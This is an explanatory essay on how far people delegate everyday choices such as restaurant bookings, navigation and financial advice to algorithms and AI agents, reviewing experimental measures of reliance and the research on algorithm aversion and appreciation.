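# How Much Everyday Decision Making People Already Hand to Algorithms, and How to Measure It

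## What counts as handing a decision to an algorithm?

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for computing a result, and in everyday speech the word mostly means a computer program. People now use these programs in many ordinary choices. Drivers follow routes from navigation apps, shoppers and viewers pick from lists that websites rank for them, and savers leave their investments to automatic programs. People ask chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini about symptoms, jobs and quarrels. Technology companies also offer AI agents, which carry out actions such as buying or booking as well as give advice.

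Delegating a decision to an algorithm means letting its output settle a choice, with little or no independent checking. A person can open a map app, and even believe what it shows, without letting it settle where to go, so any measure of delegation has to distinguish it from use and trust.

### Dinner in an unfamiliar town

Suppose a traveller in an unfamiliar town needs dinner. The traveller notices being hungry, finds out which restaurants there are, ranks them by price, distance and taste, chooses one, acts on the choice by booking or walking over, and afterwards judges whether it was a good one. Software can take over some of these steps while the traveller does the rest.

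A map app finds the options and does much of the ranking. Ask Maps, a conversational feature of Google's map app, does more of the ranking because it uses places the user has searched for or saved. In Google's example in *How we're reimagining Maps with Gemini*, a user asks for a cosy spot with a table for four and gets places with vegan options without having mentioned vegan food, so the user no longer supplies that criterion. The user still chooses, but from a short list. According to TechSpot's *Google Maps gets conversational with Gemini-powered "Ask Maps"*, the feature offers several options and completes the reservation in one tap once the user has decided.

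A review site such as Yelp also finds and ranks restaurants, using earlier diners' reviews in place of the experience the traveller lacks. A chatbot that answers with a single name finds, ranks and chooses in one reply, and the traveller can only accept it or ask again. The traveller can also act in the same window, since Yelp now lets people book a table or join a waitlist inside ChatGPT, as PYMNTS reported in *Yelp Lets Users Book Tables From Within ChatGPT* (2026).

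An AI agent also takes actions for the user. Google's Gemini has a Task mode that phones businesses, makes bookings and completes purchases within a spending cap the user can set beforehand, according to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026).

| Step | Map app | Review site | Chatbot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the need | Person | Person | Person | Person |
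| Finding options | App | Site | Chatbot | Agent |
| Ranking them | Mostly app | Mostly site | Chatbot | Agent |
| Choosing | Person, from a list | Person, from a list | Person, or chatbot if it names one place | Agent, within the person's limits |
| Acting | Person, sometimes with one tap | Person, sometimes with one tap | Person, or a linked booking service | Agent |
| Checking the result | Person | Person | Person | Person |

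*Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (2026) tracks when customers of a travel platform use its AI assistant along the path to a hotel order. The median chat comes 47% of the way along that path, close to the median hotel search (55%) and click (56%) and well before the median order (88%). These customers typically used the assistant while they were still finding and comparing hotels.

### A scale from filtering to acting alone

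Engineers studied this division of labour long before chatbots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people steer undersea vehicles remotely and how the operator's role changes with the degree of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, identified four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. In the restaurant case, these are finding, ranking, choosing and acting. Each function can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and the level can differ between functions in the same system. A map app, for example, can find every restaurant in town but leave the choice to the user.

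Parasuraman and colleagues set out ten levels of automation for making a choice. At the lowest level, the computer offers no help. At the fifth, it carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, and at the sixth, it acts unless the person vetoes it in time. At the tenth, it decides and acts without regard to the person.

A coarser scale is enough for consumer software. At the first level, software filters and ranks the options, for example by removing closed restaurants and ordering the rest. At the second, it recommends one restaurant or a few. At the third, it sets a default that takes effect unless the person changes it, such as a restaurant and time already filled in on a booking form. The person can then hand over the choice by doing nothing. At the fourth, an agent prepares the whole booking and waits for approval, and at the fifth, it books without asking.

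A product's place on this scale depends on design as well as ability. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) sort agents by the user's role (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer) and argue that developers can choose the level deliberately. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every step has little autonomy. The level can also change within a single errand. If Gemini phones a restaurant that has no table at seven, it can accept one at half past seven if the user approved instructions allowing this before the call. It cannot give a card number, so it must return to the user if the restaurant asks for a deposit (GeekRadar, *Gemini can take a later table*, 2026).

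Some choices suit the upper end better than others. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026) proposes three tests: whether the person can state the preference, whether anyone can verify the outcome, and how large and reversible the consequences are. People can hand a choice entirely to an agent if it does well on all three tests. Choosing dinner has low stakes but does rather badly on the other two tests, since people often cannot say what they feel like eating until they see it.

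The scale describes the software but not what the person does with it, which seriously limits its use for measuring delegation. A traveller who always picks the first name on a ranked list has handed over more than one who checks an agent's proposal against two guidebooks before approving it. *From Information to Delegation* (2026) shows how much a count of actions alone could leave out. It sorts consumers' conversations with AI about money by whether the AI informs, shapes or acts. In the United States, 58.6% of the conversation segments reached the shaping level and 0.3% the acting level, and the share in which the AI executed a financial decision rounded to zero. Any delegation in those conversations therefore happened when users decided what to do with the advice.

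### Use, trust, reliance and delegation

Use means only that a person operates the system. Someone who scrolls through a review site and then eats at the hotel as planned has used the site, even though it didn't change their decision.

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour, measured by how much the system's output changes a person's choice. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it, since an operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or find that using it takes more effort than it saves. People can also rely on a system too much or too little. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew failed to intervene when an automated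 navigation system malfunctioned, and paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit. Overreliance means following a system when it is wrong and one's own judgment would have been right, and underreliance means keeping one's own wrong judgment when the system is right.

People can trust one source more and still rely more on another. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but turned to AI more often, largely because asking it had no social consequences. One student knew that AI makes mistakes but valued being able to check things "privately without anyone judging me".

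*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) compares people's trust in an AI with their willingness to delegate to it. In the study, 56 engineering students each watched seven short videos, with a question about each video and an answer presented as coming from an AI. After each answer, they rated their trust from 0 to 4 and said how they would treat the AI on a similar task in future. In 58.7% of the 392 cases they would use it and verify the output independently, in 29.1% they would reject it, and in about 12% they would delegate fully. Higher trust went with more delegation, but of the 64 cases with the top trust rating, students chose full delegation in 27 and use with verification in 37. A survey question about trust is therefore a poor substitute for a count of what people delegate. The study recorded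 only the stated intentions of a young, technically trained group, who may act differently on a busy day.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) define delegation to AI as adopting a system's recommendation, interpretation or framing in a consequential decision with limited independent verification, limited comparison with alternatives, or less deliberation. Any one of the three is enough. Asking a chatbot for background information may become delegation when the person accepts the answer as the basis for action. To detect this shift, their paper, *The social consequences of AI delegation*, suggests checking whether people adopt the AI's recommendation when it conflicts with their earlier view or with expert advice, and whether they search less, spend less time on the options, seek fewer second opinions or become less willing to justify the decision in their own words.

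Surveys show growing numbers of people consulting AI about health, law, money and personal troubles, but Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno write that these studies "do not yet establish widespread delegation in the strong sense". Most of them record intentions, willingness, adoption or self-reported use, and few observe what people did with the advice.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and boundaries. By that standard, the traveller who follows a chatbot's tip has delegated nothing. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults about 45 possible uses of AI agents. They conclude that delegation is a mixture of who executes the task, how far the person and the agent collaborate, who leads and who holds final authority.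 Many respondents wanted the agent to do most of the work but wanted to keep final authority themselves. The behavioural definition is more useful for everyday choices, because people rarely transfer responsibility to an app formally. However, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno's version would need to drop the word "consequential" to cover choices like what to have for dinner.

### Choices people hand over and decisions about them

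People can hand a decision to an algorithm only if the decision was theirs to make. Much public argument about algorithms concerns decisions that institutions make about people. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, describes banks that use AI to decide who gets credit, employers that use it to select applicants, and public bodies that use it to settle claims for unemployment benefit. In these cases, the choice never belonged to the applicant. A spam filter works just as automatically, but it sorts mail that the recipient could have sorted.

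Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough attention to contrary evidence. A bank employee who approves whatever the credit software proposes shows this bias, and a traveller with a map app may too. In the bank's case, it is the employee who has delegated a decision, not the borrower. Some services combine a company's decisions with those of its users. A video site's owner decides what to show and the viewer decides what to open, but only the viewer's decision belongs in a count of choices that people hand over.

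### Why handing over can be sensible

Saving effort is the most obvious reason to hand a decision to an algorithm. In a Google example relayed by Newsroom America, Gemini called two car dealerships at once, waited on hold and booked a service appointment in under five minutes. Checking every result thoroughly would use up the time saved. Accuracy is another reason, since software can compare more options than a tired person will. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models AI agents as shoppers less constrained by limited attention than humans are. AI advice can also give people access to expertise when professionals are unavailable or too expensive, as Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno acknowledge.

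But they add that a human adviser has professional responsibility and liability, while a person who follows a chatbot may have no recourse. The trade-off also depends on what the person would have done without the chatbot. Someone who could not have seen a doctor gains more from its advice, and gives up less, than someone who would have made an appointment. Not everyone wants the effort removed. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, respondents who expected automation to take away personal fulfilment were less willing to hand the task over.

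### What a measurement has to fix

Any count of decisions handed to algorithms must settle whether to include cases like restaurant bookings made through ChatGPT. In September 2026, restaurants seated 190,000 diners who booked through the ChatGPT option of OpenTable, a reservation service, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenTable's ChatGPT Integration Accounted for 190,000 Seated Covers in September* (2026).

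The first question is what counts as one decision. The figure counts "covers", meaning people seated, so a party of four adds four even though they may have made one decision together. Splitting that decision into finding, ranking, choosing and booking would raise the count again. Standing instructions can lower it, because a person who switches on a spam filter decides once and the filter then sorts thousands of messages.

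Whether people who book a restaurant through ChatGPT have handed it a decision depends on the definition. Some may have asked it where to eat and taken the first name, while others may have already picked the restaurant and wanted only the booking. Both groups delegated if delegating means having the algorithm carry out the action, but only the first did if it means letting the algorithm make the choice. Researchers can't distinguish the two groups from booking records alone.

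The last element is the counterfactual choice, which is what the person would have chosen without the system. Agreement with a system's output is weak evidence of influence, because the person may have reached the same answer alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) makes this objection to studies that score reliance by agreement. An experimenter can ask for an answer before showing the advice, but a booking record doesn't include an earlier answer. OpenTable's total would be the same whether ChatGPT had sent every diner somewhere new or had only taken bookings they would have made anyway.

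## How do researchers measure whether someone relied on an algorithm?

Most laboratory measures of reliance compare a person's first answer, given before any advice, with the final one.

### Weight of advice

For numerical estimates, researchers mostly use the judge-advisor experiment, in which the participant (the judge) makes an estimate, sees advice and then gives a final estimate. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph. Everyone saw the same advice, 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Some participants read that it came from an algorithm, and others that it came from people in an earlier study. Because the advice was identical, any difference in how the two groups used it had to come from the label.

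The usual score is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the first estimate is 100, the advice is 200 and the final estimate is 150, the person has moved 50 of the possible 100, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person kept the first estimate, and a weight of 1 means they adopted the advice. According to Logg and colleagues, someone who wants to be accurate and has advice from one randomly chosen person should generally average the two estimates, which gives a weight of 0.5. People typically move only 30–35% of the way toward the advice. A weight well above 0.5 may be appropriate for a good algorithm, so researchers cannot tell from the weight alone whether someone relied on it too much or too little.

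The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero. *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates* excluded 2.6% of its age trials and 1.0% of its trustworthiness trials for this reason. Yet advice that confirms a first estimate can still have an effect. In *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, advice close to people's first estimates made them more confident in their final ones, even when it had zero weight. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* therefore proposes a measure based on the probabilities people assign to all possible answers, which captures changes in confidence as well as in the best guess.

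The weight can also be misleading when the advice is very close to the first estimate. If someone starts at 100, sees advice of 102 and ends at 105, the weight is 2.5, although the person hardly moved. Researchers commonly set weights above 1 to 1 and weights below 0 to 0. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* reports that people overshoot the advice in about 6% of cases in the literature. That study also used absolute differences in the formula, which hides the direction of the move. A person who goes from 100 down to 50 after advice of 200 scores 0.5, the same as one who goes up to 150.

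Moving extreme weights to the nearest limit, 0 or 1, can distort the results. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, asked 89 people to use a slider to estimate the proportions of blue and orange in a moving display. The weight given to advice fell outside the range from 0 to 1 in 26% of cases, probably in large part because people cannot place a slider exactly. This adjustment created tall peaks at 0 and 1 that were absent from the raw data, as if many participants had ignored the advice or copied it.

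An average weight can also mislead. If half of a group adopts the advice completely and the other half ignores it, the average is 0.5 although nobody compromised. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, split the process into two stages. People first decline the advice, adopt it or choose to compromise, and those who compromise then decide how far to move. Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed Logg and colleagues' data and found that the algorithm label affected the first stage, making people more likely to adopt the advice outright. This matters for measuring delegation because only people who adopt the advice outright have let it determine their answer.

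Love and colleagues, by contrast, found that most participants averaged the advice with their own judgment. Participants made the same kind of judgment about a hundred times and saw the correct answer after each trial, which may have encouraged a steady strategy. The mix of copying, ignoring and averaging seems to depend on the task, so a study should report the whole distribution of weights along with the mean.

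### Agreeing, switching and choosing to delegate

Many everyday choices have no halfway point, such as whether to turn left or right or whether to book a medical appointment. The simplest measure for these choices is the agreement rate, the share of final choices that match the system's recommendation. Researchers can calculate it from ordinary records, without asking people for their answer before they see the recommendation.

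The agreement rate includes answers that people would have reached alone. If a person would have given the AI's answer to 80 of 100 yes/no questions anyway, the agreement rate is 80% even if the person never looks at the AI's answers. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) sorts decisions by what the person would do with and without the advice. A decision is "always aligned" if it matches the recommendation either way, "never aligned" if it matches neither way, "yielding" if it matches only when the person sees the recommendation, and "contrarian" if it matches only when the person does not. The agreement rate counts both yielding and always aligned decisions, but of the two, the advice changed only the yielding ones.

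The switch rate is the share of cases in which a person changes to the advice, out of those where their first answer differs from it. If the person above switches on 10 of the 20 conflicting questions, the switch rate is 50% while the agreement rate is 90%. Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues (2024) used this design with rock-paper-scissors in *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*. Players made a provisional choice, saw a recommendation from an algorithm that looked for patterns in the opponent's play, and then stayed or switched. They played in sets of 50 rounds, so the researchers could track their reliance from round to round.

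Researchers can also estimate switching without asking for a first answer. They show the algorithm's recommendation to one randomly chosen group, hide it from another, and record it for both. If 80% of choices match the recommendation when it is hidden and 90% match when it is visible, people switched to the recommendation in about 10% of decisions, assuming that nobody goes against advice because they saw it. This method works for products in ordinary use, but it gives only a figure for the whole group, so researchers can't tell which decisions the advice changed.

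A third method ties money to the choice to delegate. In one of Logg and colleagues' experiments, participants chose whether a statistical model's estimate or their own would determine their bonus. This comes close to strict delegation, because the model's answer counts in full and the participant can lose money by choosing badly. But someone who refuses the model may distrust algorithms or may just be overconfident in their own judgment. To separate these explanations, Logg and colleagues had another group choose between the model's estimate and another participant's. Love and colleagues object that an either-or choice cannot distinguish a slight preference from a strong one.

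Asking people how much they rely on a system is easier than using any of these designs, but their answers can differ from what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's recommendation, so the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in that behaviour.

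### Separating good reliance from bad

The switch rate doesn't separate sensible switches to right advice from harmful switches to wrong advice, so *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) replaces it with two rates. Relative AI reliance is the rate at which people switch when their first answer is wrong and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is the rate at which they keep their first answer when it is right and the AI is wrong. Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The paper leaves out cases in which the AI confirms the first answer, because nobody can tell whether the person then relied on the AI or on themselves.

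Suppose two people each disagree with an AI on 50 yes/no questions. For each person, the AI is right on 40 of the questions and the person is right on 10.

| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI when it is right | 30 of 40 | 34 of 40 |
| Follows the AI when it is wrong | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Share of conflicting advice followed | 72% | 72% |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.75 | 0.85 |
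| Relative self-reliance | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Correct final answers | 34 of 50 | 42 of 50 |

A and B switch at the same rate, but B is much better at telling when to switch. Always following the AI would give 40 correct answers, which is more than A got. B did better than both the AI alone and their own unaided judgment. Schemmer and colleagues use the term "appropriate reliance" only when the person and the AI together outperform either one alone, as they do in B's case.

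They tried out the two rates in an experiment where about 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant classified 16 reviews before and after seeing an AI's verdict, and the researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. For some participants, the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced its verdict. Relative AI reliance was 30% without highlighting and 39% with it, a borderline statistically significant difference. Relative self-reliance barely changed, at 72% without highlighting and 69% with it. The highlighting therefore seems to have helped people accept good advice without making them noticeably more likely to accept bad advice, although neither group did significantly better than people working alone.

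In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance than explanations without them, but lower relative self-reliance, meaning that people followed the AI more whether it was right or wrong. A single accuracy score could have hidden this because the gains and losses partly cancel out. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) also reports results separately for correct and incorrect advice. Participants rejected incorrect advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, and the study found no evidence that explanations helped them tell good advice from bad.

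Researchers use different terms for the same behavior. In a comparison by Raees and Papangelis, a person who drops a wrong answer and follows correct advice shows "correct AI reliance" under one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" under another. Comparing studies therefore requires checking which combinations of first answer, advice and final answer each term covers.

Both rates can be calculated only when there is a correct answer, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer. Researchers can check whether someone correctly identified a fake review, but they can't mark a choice of restaurant right or wrong. For matters of taste, they can still measure whether people switched, but they need some other standard, such as later satisfaction, to judge whether switching was wise.

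### Relying the wrong amount or at the wrong times

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) say that people should ideally follow an AI's recommendations if and only if they are correct. This standard can be unfair. If an AI is right in 80% of its disagreements with a person and gives no clue to when it is wrong, the person's best policy is to follow it every time. Someone who does so has a relative self-reliance of 0, the worst possible score, although nobody with the same information could expect to make more correct decisions.

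*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people's reliance on an AI with that of a rational decision-maker. It defines the reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own, which is the same as the switch rate. The rational decision-maker sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and picks the better bet. The appropriate reliance level is the rate at which this decision-maker would choose the AI. Underreliance and overreliance therefore refer to an overall rate below or above that level, rather than to single mistakes.

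The measure uses four scores, which persons A and B can illustrate. The baseline is the score from the better of two blanket policies, always following the AI or never following it, which here is 40 correct answers. The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score. If the questions contain enough clues to pick the right answer every time, the benchmark is 50, and the appropriate reliance level is 80%, because the AI is right in 40 of the 50 disagreements. Combining the person's judgment with the AI's could then add at most 10 correct answers, the gap between the baseline and the benchmark.

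Guo and colleagues next force the ideal decision-maker to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does. A and B both follow it 36 times. An ideal decision-maker held to that number would follow it in 36 of the 40 cases in which it is right and miss the other 4, for a score of 46. The fourth score is what the person actually achieved, 34 for A and 42 for B. Two losses follow:

- Reliance loss = (benchmark − score of the constrained ideal) / gap = (50 − 46) / 10 = 0.4 for both people.
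- Discrimination loss = (score of the constrained ideal − actual score) / gap = (46 − 34) / 10 = 1.2 for A and (46 − 42) / 10 = 0.4 for B.

Both people follow the AI slightly too rarely and lose the same amount as a result. A also loses three times as much as B by following it on the wrong questions. Telling people how accurate the AI is overall may correct how often they follow it, but A mainly needs help spotting its mistakes.

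Real cases rarely contain enough information for a perfect score. Guo and colleagues therefore estimate an upper limit for the benchmark by treating each recorded case as fully predictable, and a lower limit by grouping similar cases and finding the best choice for each group.

They also reanalysed three earlier experiments, and some of the conclusions changed. Bansal and colleagues had given people questions from a law-school admission test, along with answers from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explaining the AI's answers did not improve participants' performance, and the experimenters suspected that the explanations made people overrely on the AI. The reanalysis showed that participants did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions.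 In an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by also using their judgment, so the study was poorly suited to showing whether people and AI do better together.

The third reanalysis covers a study by Fogliato and colleagues, in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction from the start, and others made their own prediction before seeing it. Those who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Asking for a first answer can therefore change the reliance it is meant to measure, and people who see a recommendation at once, as they do in most apps, may behave differently from participants in a judge-advisor experiment.

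Guo and colleagues' method assumes that the person picks either their own answer or the AI's, so it does not yet cover numerical estimates, where people can choose a number between the two. It also needs a way to score each outcome, so it has the same difficulty with matters of taste.

### From one session to months of use

Reliance can shift within a single sitting. In Love and colleagues' experiment, which took about 25 minutes, the average weight of advice was 0.57 while the advice was accurate, fell to 0.32 when it became less accurate, and recovered only to 0.46 when the accuracy returned. In Gill and colleagues' game, players who rejected the algorithm's advice in one round tended to reject it again in the next, whatever the result. A driver who has used the same navigation app for a year has had far more time to form such habits.

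Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithm-assisted decisions published between 2023 and mid-2026. Every trial included people who used an algorithm more than once, but only 51 examined how the effect of assistance changed with repeated exposure or whether it lasted after assistance ended. The median trial had 89 decision-makers, and the median number of decisions per person was 28.

Wang and Baiocchi recommend estimating four effects, each of which compares people at the same point in time who have different histories of getting the algorithm's help. In an invented example, 70% of people who have never had help make the hundredth decision in a trial correctly, compared with 80% of those getting help for the first time, 74% of those who have had it all along, and 66% of those who had it until this decision.

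| Effect | Comparison | Example, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Help all along against no help ever | 74 − 70 = +4 |
| Immediate | Help for the first time now against no help ever | 80 − 70 = +10 |
| Habituation | Help all along against help for the first time now | 74 − 80 = −6 |
| Skilling | Help until now, then none, against no help ever | 66 − 70 = −4 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A short experiment with newcomers mostly captures the immediate effect, which in this example is more than twice the benefit that remains after long use. A negative skilling effect is a sign of deskilling. The habituation effect may arise because people begin to accept everything the algorithm recommends, or because they tire of it and stop paying attention. Wang and Baiocchi suggest follow-up interviews to find out which. Researchers could also make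 the same comparisons with the agreement rate as the outcome, to see whether people came to follow the algorithm more or less often.

Estimating all four effects requires an unusual study design. The most common design in the review gives each person help with every decision or with none, which measures the global effect but cannot separate its parts. Another design randomly assigns help to each decision, so every participant makes some decisions with help and some without. Habits from the assisted decisions then affect the unassisted ones, and the assisted decisions reflect less exposure to the help than people would have in normal use.

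Wang and Baiocchi calculate the resulting error for a simple model in which people agree with an algorithm more as they get used to it. In a long trial, the estimate of the global effect is off by −(1 − p)(2a − 1)b, where p is the share of decisions made with the algorithm's help, a is the algorithm's accuracy and b is the increase in agreement under full exposure. If people have help with half their decisions, the algorithm is right 80% of the time and habit adds 20 percentage points to agreement, the error is −0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = −0.06, so the trial would understate the algorithm's benefit by 6 percentage points.

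Their alternative is the "stepped double wedge", in which some people have help throughout, some never have it, some start at staggered times and some stop at staggered times. At any given point, researchers can measure the immediate effect by comparing people who are just starting with those who have not yet had help, habituation by comparing people who have had help all along with those just starting, and skilling by comparing people who have just stopped with those who have never had help.

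Each comparison in the double wedge uses only some of the participants, so the estimates are noisier. In simulations of people growing used to an algorithm, the double wedge needed at least about 175 decision-makers to estimate the global effect more accurately than the decision-by-decision design when habit was strong, and about 3,700 when it was weak. Most trials in the review were much smaller. But the double wedge can also estimate the other three effects, which the decision-by-decision design cannot do without extra assumptions.

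Even this design covers only the period of the trial. To learn what happens after six months, researchers would have to run the trial that long or make strong assumptions about how the trend continues. Wang and Baiocchi also assume that the algorithm stays the same and gives one definite recommendation. A chatbot writes free text that depends on the user's question, and it may adapt to the user. If someone agrees with a chatbot more after a year, they may have become less critical, or the chatbot may have adapted to what they like to hear.

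## Do people avoid algorithmic advice or prefer it?

Some experiments have found algorithm aversion, in which people use an algorithm's advice less than human advice that is equally good or worse. Others have found algorithm appreciation, in which people use the same advice more when it appears to come from an algorithm rather than a person. Much of this conflict is explained by differences in what participants knew about the algorithm and what they could choose instead of it.

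### Two influential sets of experiments

According to Logg and colleagues, the belief that people distrust algorithms became widely accepted through anecdotes, decades before anyone tested it. In 1954, for example, the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book arguing that statistical formulas predict better than experts, and the experts did not believe it.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran the best-known test, in *Algorithm aversion*. In one task, participants ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers and could use either a statistical model's estimate or their own. Before choosing, they saw the model's past performance, their own, both, or, in a control group, neither. People who had seen the model make mistakes chose it less often, but they were more forgiving of their own mistakes. Choosing the model less often made their answers worse, because it was more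 accurate on average than a single participant.

Logg and colleagues point out that people in the control groups, who had seen no results, either preferred the model or were indifferent. The experiments therefore showed that people lost confidence in the model after seeing it make errors, but later papers often cited them as proof that people distrust algorithms in general.

Logg and colleagues' own experiments compared the weight that people gave to identical advice under two different labels.

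| What participants estimated | Weight when the source was "an algorithm" | Weight when the source was other people |
|---|---|---|
| A man's weight, from a photograph | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Pop songs' places in the next chart | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How much a stranger would like a possible date | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The advice was always an average of earlier participants' guesses, so it was accurate to describe it as coming from either people or an algorithm. Logg and colleagues showed the dating experiment to 119 researchers and offered a bonus for accurate predictions. The researchers expected participants to give human advice 0.14 more weight than algorithmic advice, but participants had given algorithmic advice about 0.11 more.

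People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still rely on it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, some received the guess of one randomly chosen person and others received an algorithm's estimate based on 314 people. The first group gave the person's guess an average weight of 0.24, and the second gave the algorithm's estimate 0.34. The most accurate weights would have been 0.5 and 1, so the second group fell much further short.

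Experience also changed the result. Logg and colleagues gave four estimation tasks to 301 members of the public and 70 US national security professionals, whose jobs involved more forecasting. One question was whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. Members of the public gave more weight to algorithmic advice than to human advice, but the professionals largely ignored both. This hurt the professionals' accuracy, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when algorithmic advice was available. They were reluctant to take any advice, which is different from algorithm aversion.

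### Why the results differ

Logg and colleagues' participants did not see the algorithm make mistakes, so their results do not contradict Dietvorst and colleagues' findings. Which results are more relevant to everyday life depends on how quickly people learn that advice was wrong. A driver stuck in traffic finds out within minutes, while someone saving for retirement may not find out for decades. People also do not always reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it make mistakes. In experiments by Dijkstra that Logg and colleagues review, participants agreed with an argument more when it came from an "expert system" than from a human, and continued to do so after seeing the system err.

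Results also differ by whether the alternative to the algorithm is one's own judgment or someone else's. In Logg and colleagues' bonus experiment, which used the airline task with 403 people, 88% of one group chose the model over another participant, and 66% of a second group still chose it over themselves. Both groups were about equally confident in the model, but people were more confident in their own estimates than in a stranger's. The lower share in the second group therefore seems to come from confidence in oneself rather than distrust of algorithms.

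Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, note that some earlier studies also gave the human adviser an advantage by telling participants less about the algorithm's expertise or accuracy than about the human's. Someone choosing between "a doctor" and "a computer" may reasonably pick the doctor because they know what a doctor's training involves. In three experiments with 841 people, Schaap and colleagues varied how much control participants would keep over financial and romantic decisions and how good the outcomes would be, for both human and algorithmic decision-makers. They found little evidence that people reject algorithms by default. Participants traded control against better outcomes, and the balance depended on the kind of decision.

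Another explanation is that people's stated views of algorithmic advice don't match their behavior. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), cited by Schaap and colleagues, found that people's stated preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice did not predict whether or how they used it. In *A simple explanation reconciles "algorithm aversion" and "algorithm appreciation"*, Logg and Schlund (2024) attribute the conflict itself to the difference between hypothetical and real judgments. On this view, someone may object to the idea of an algorithm choosing a date but still use its advice when making an actual prediction.

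### Combining hundreds of experiments

Whether people prefer algorithmic advice also depends on the type of task. Comparing many tasks requires a meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies. The usual measure is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (how much individual scores vary). In the studies below, d is positive when people favoured AI and negative when they favoured humans.

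In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, published in *Psychological Bulletin*, Qin and colleagues (2025) combined 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people prefer AI only when it seems more capable than humans and the task does not seem to need personalisation, meaning attention to someone's individual circumstances. The effect size (d) was 0.27 when both conditions held and −0.50 when either failed. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen score for AI would be higher than a randomly chosen score for a human about 58% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second.

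MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection and sorting large datasets as tasks where people tend to favour AI, and therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis as tasks where they resist it. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* reports each combination of conditions separately. With eight outliers removed, the averages are:

| | Little need for personalisation | Strong need for personalisation |
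|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable than humans | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI does not seem more capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

High capability is therefore not enough to make people prefer AI for a task that seems personal. Logg and colleagues' dating experiment is consistent with this, because its participants were predicting a stranger's taste and did not need advice that fitted their own.

The two conditions still leave much unexplained. In the combination most favourable to AI, the range that should contain 80% of true effects in similar studies runs from −0.14 to 0.67, so a new study could easily find mild aversion. MIT Sloan reports that a group of coders, rather than the original participants, rated how capable AI seemed and how much personalisation each task needed. The coders' impressions may differ from those of the participants, some of whom took part two decades ago. The latest article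 in the analysis dates from 2022, so the results are weak evidence of how people respond to modern chatbots.

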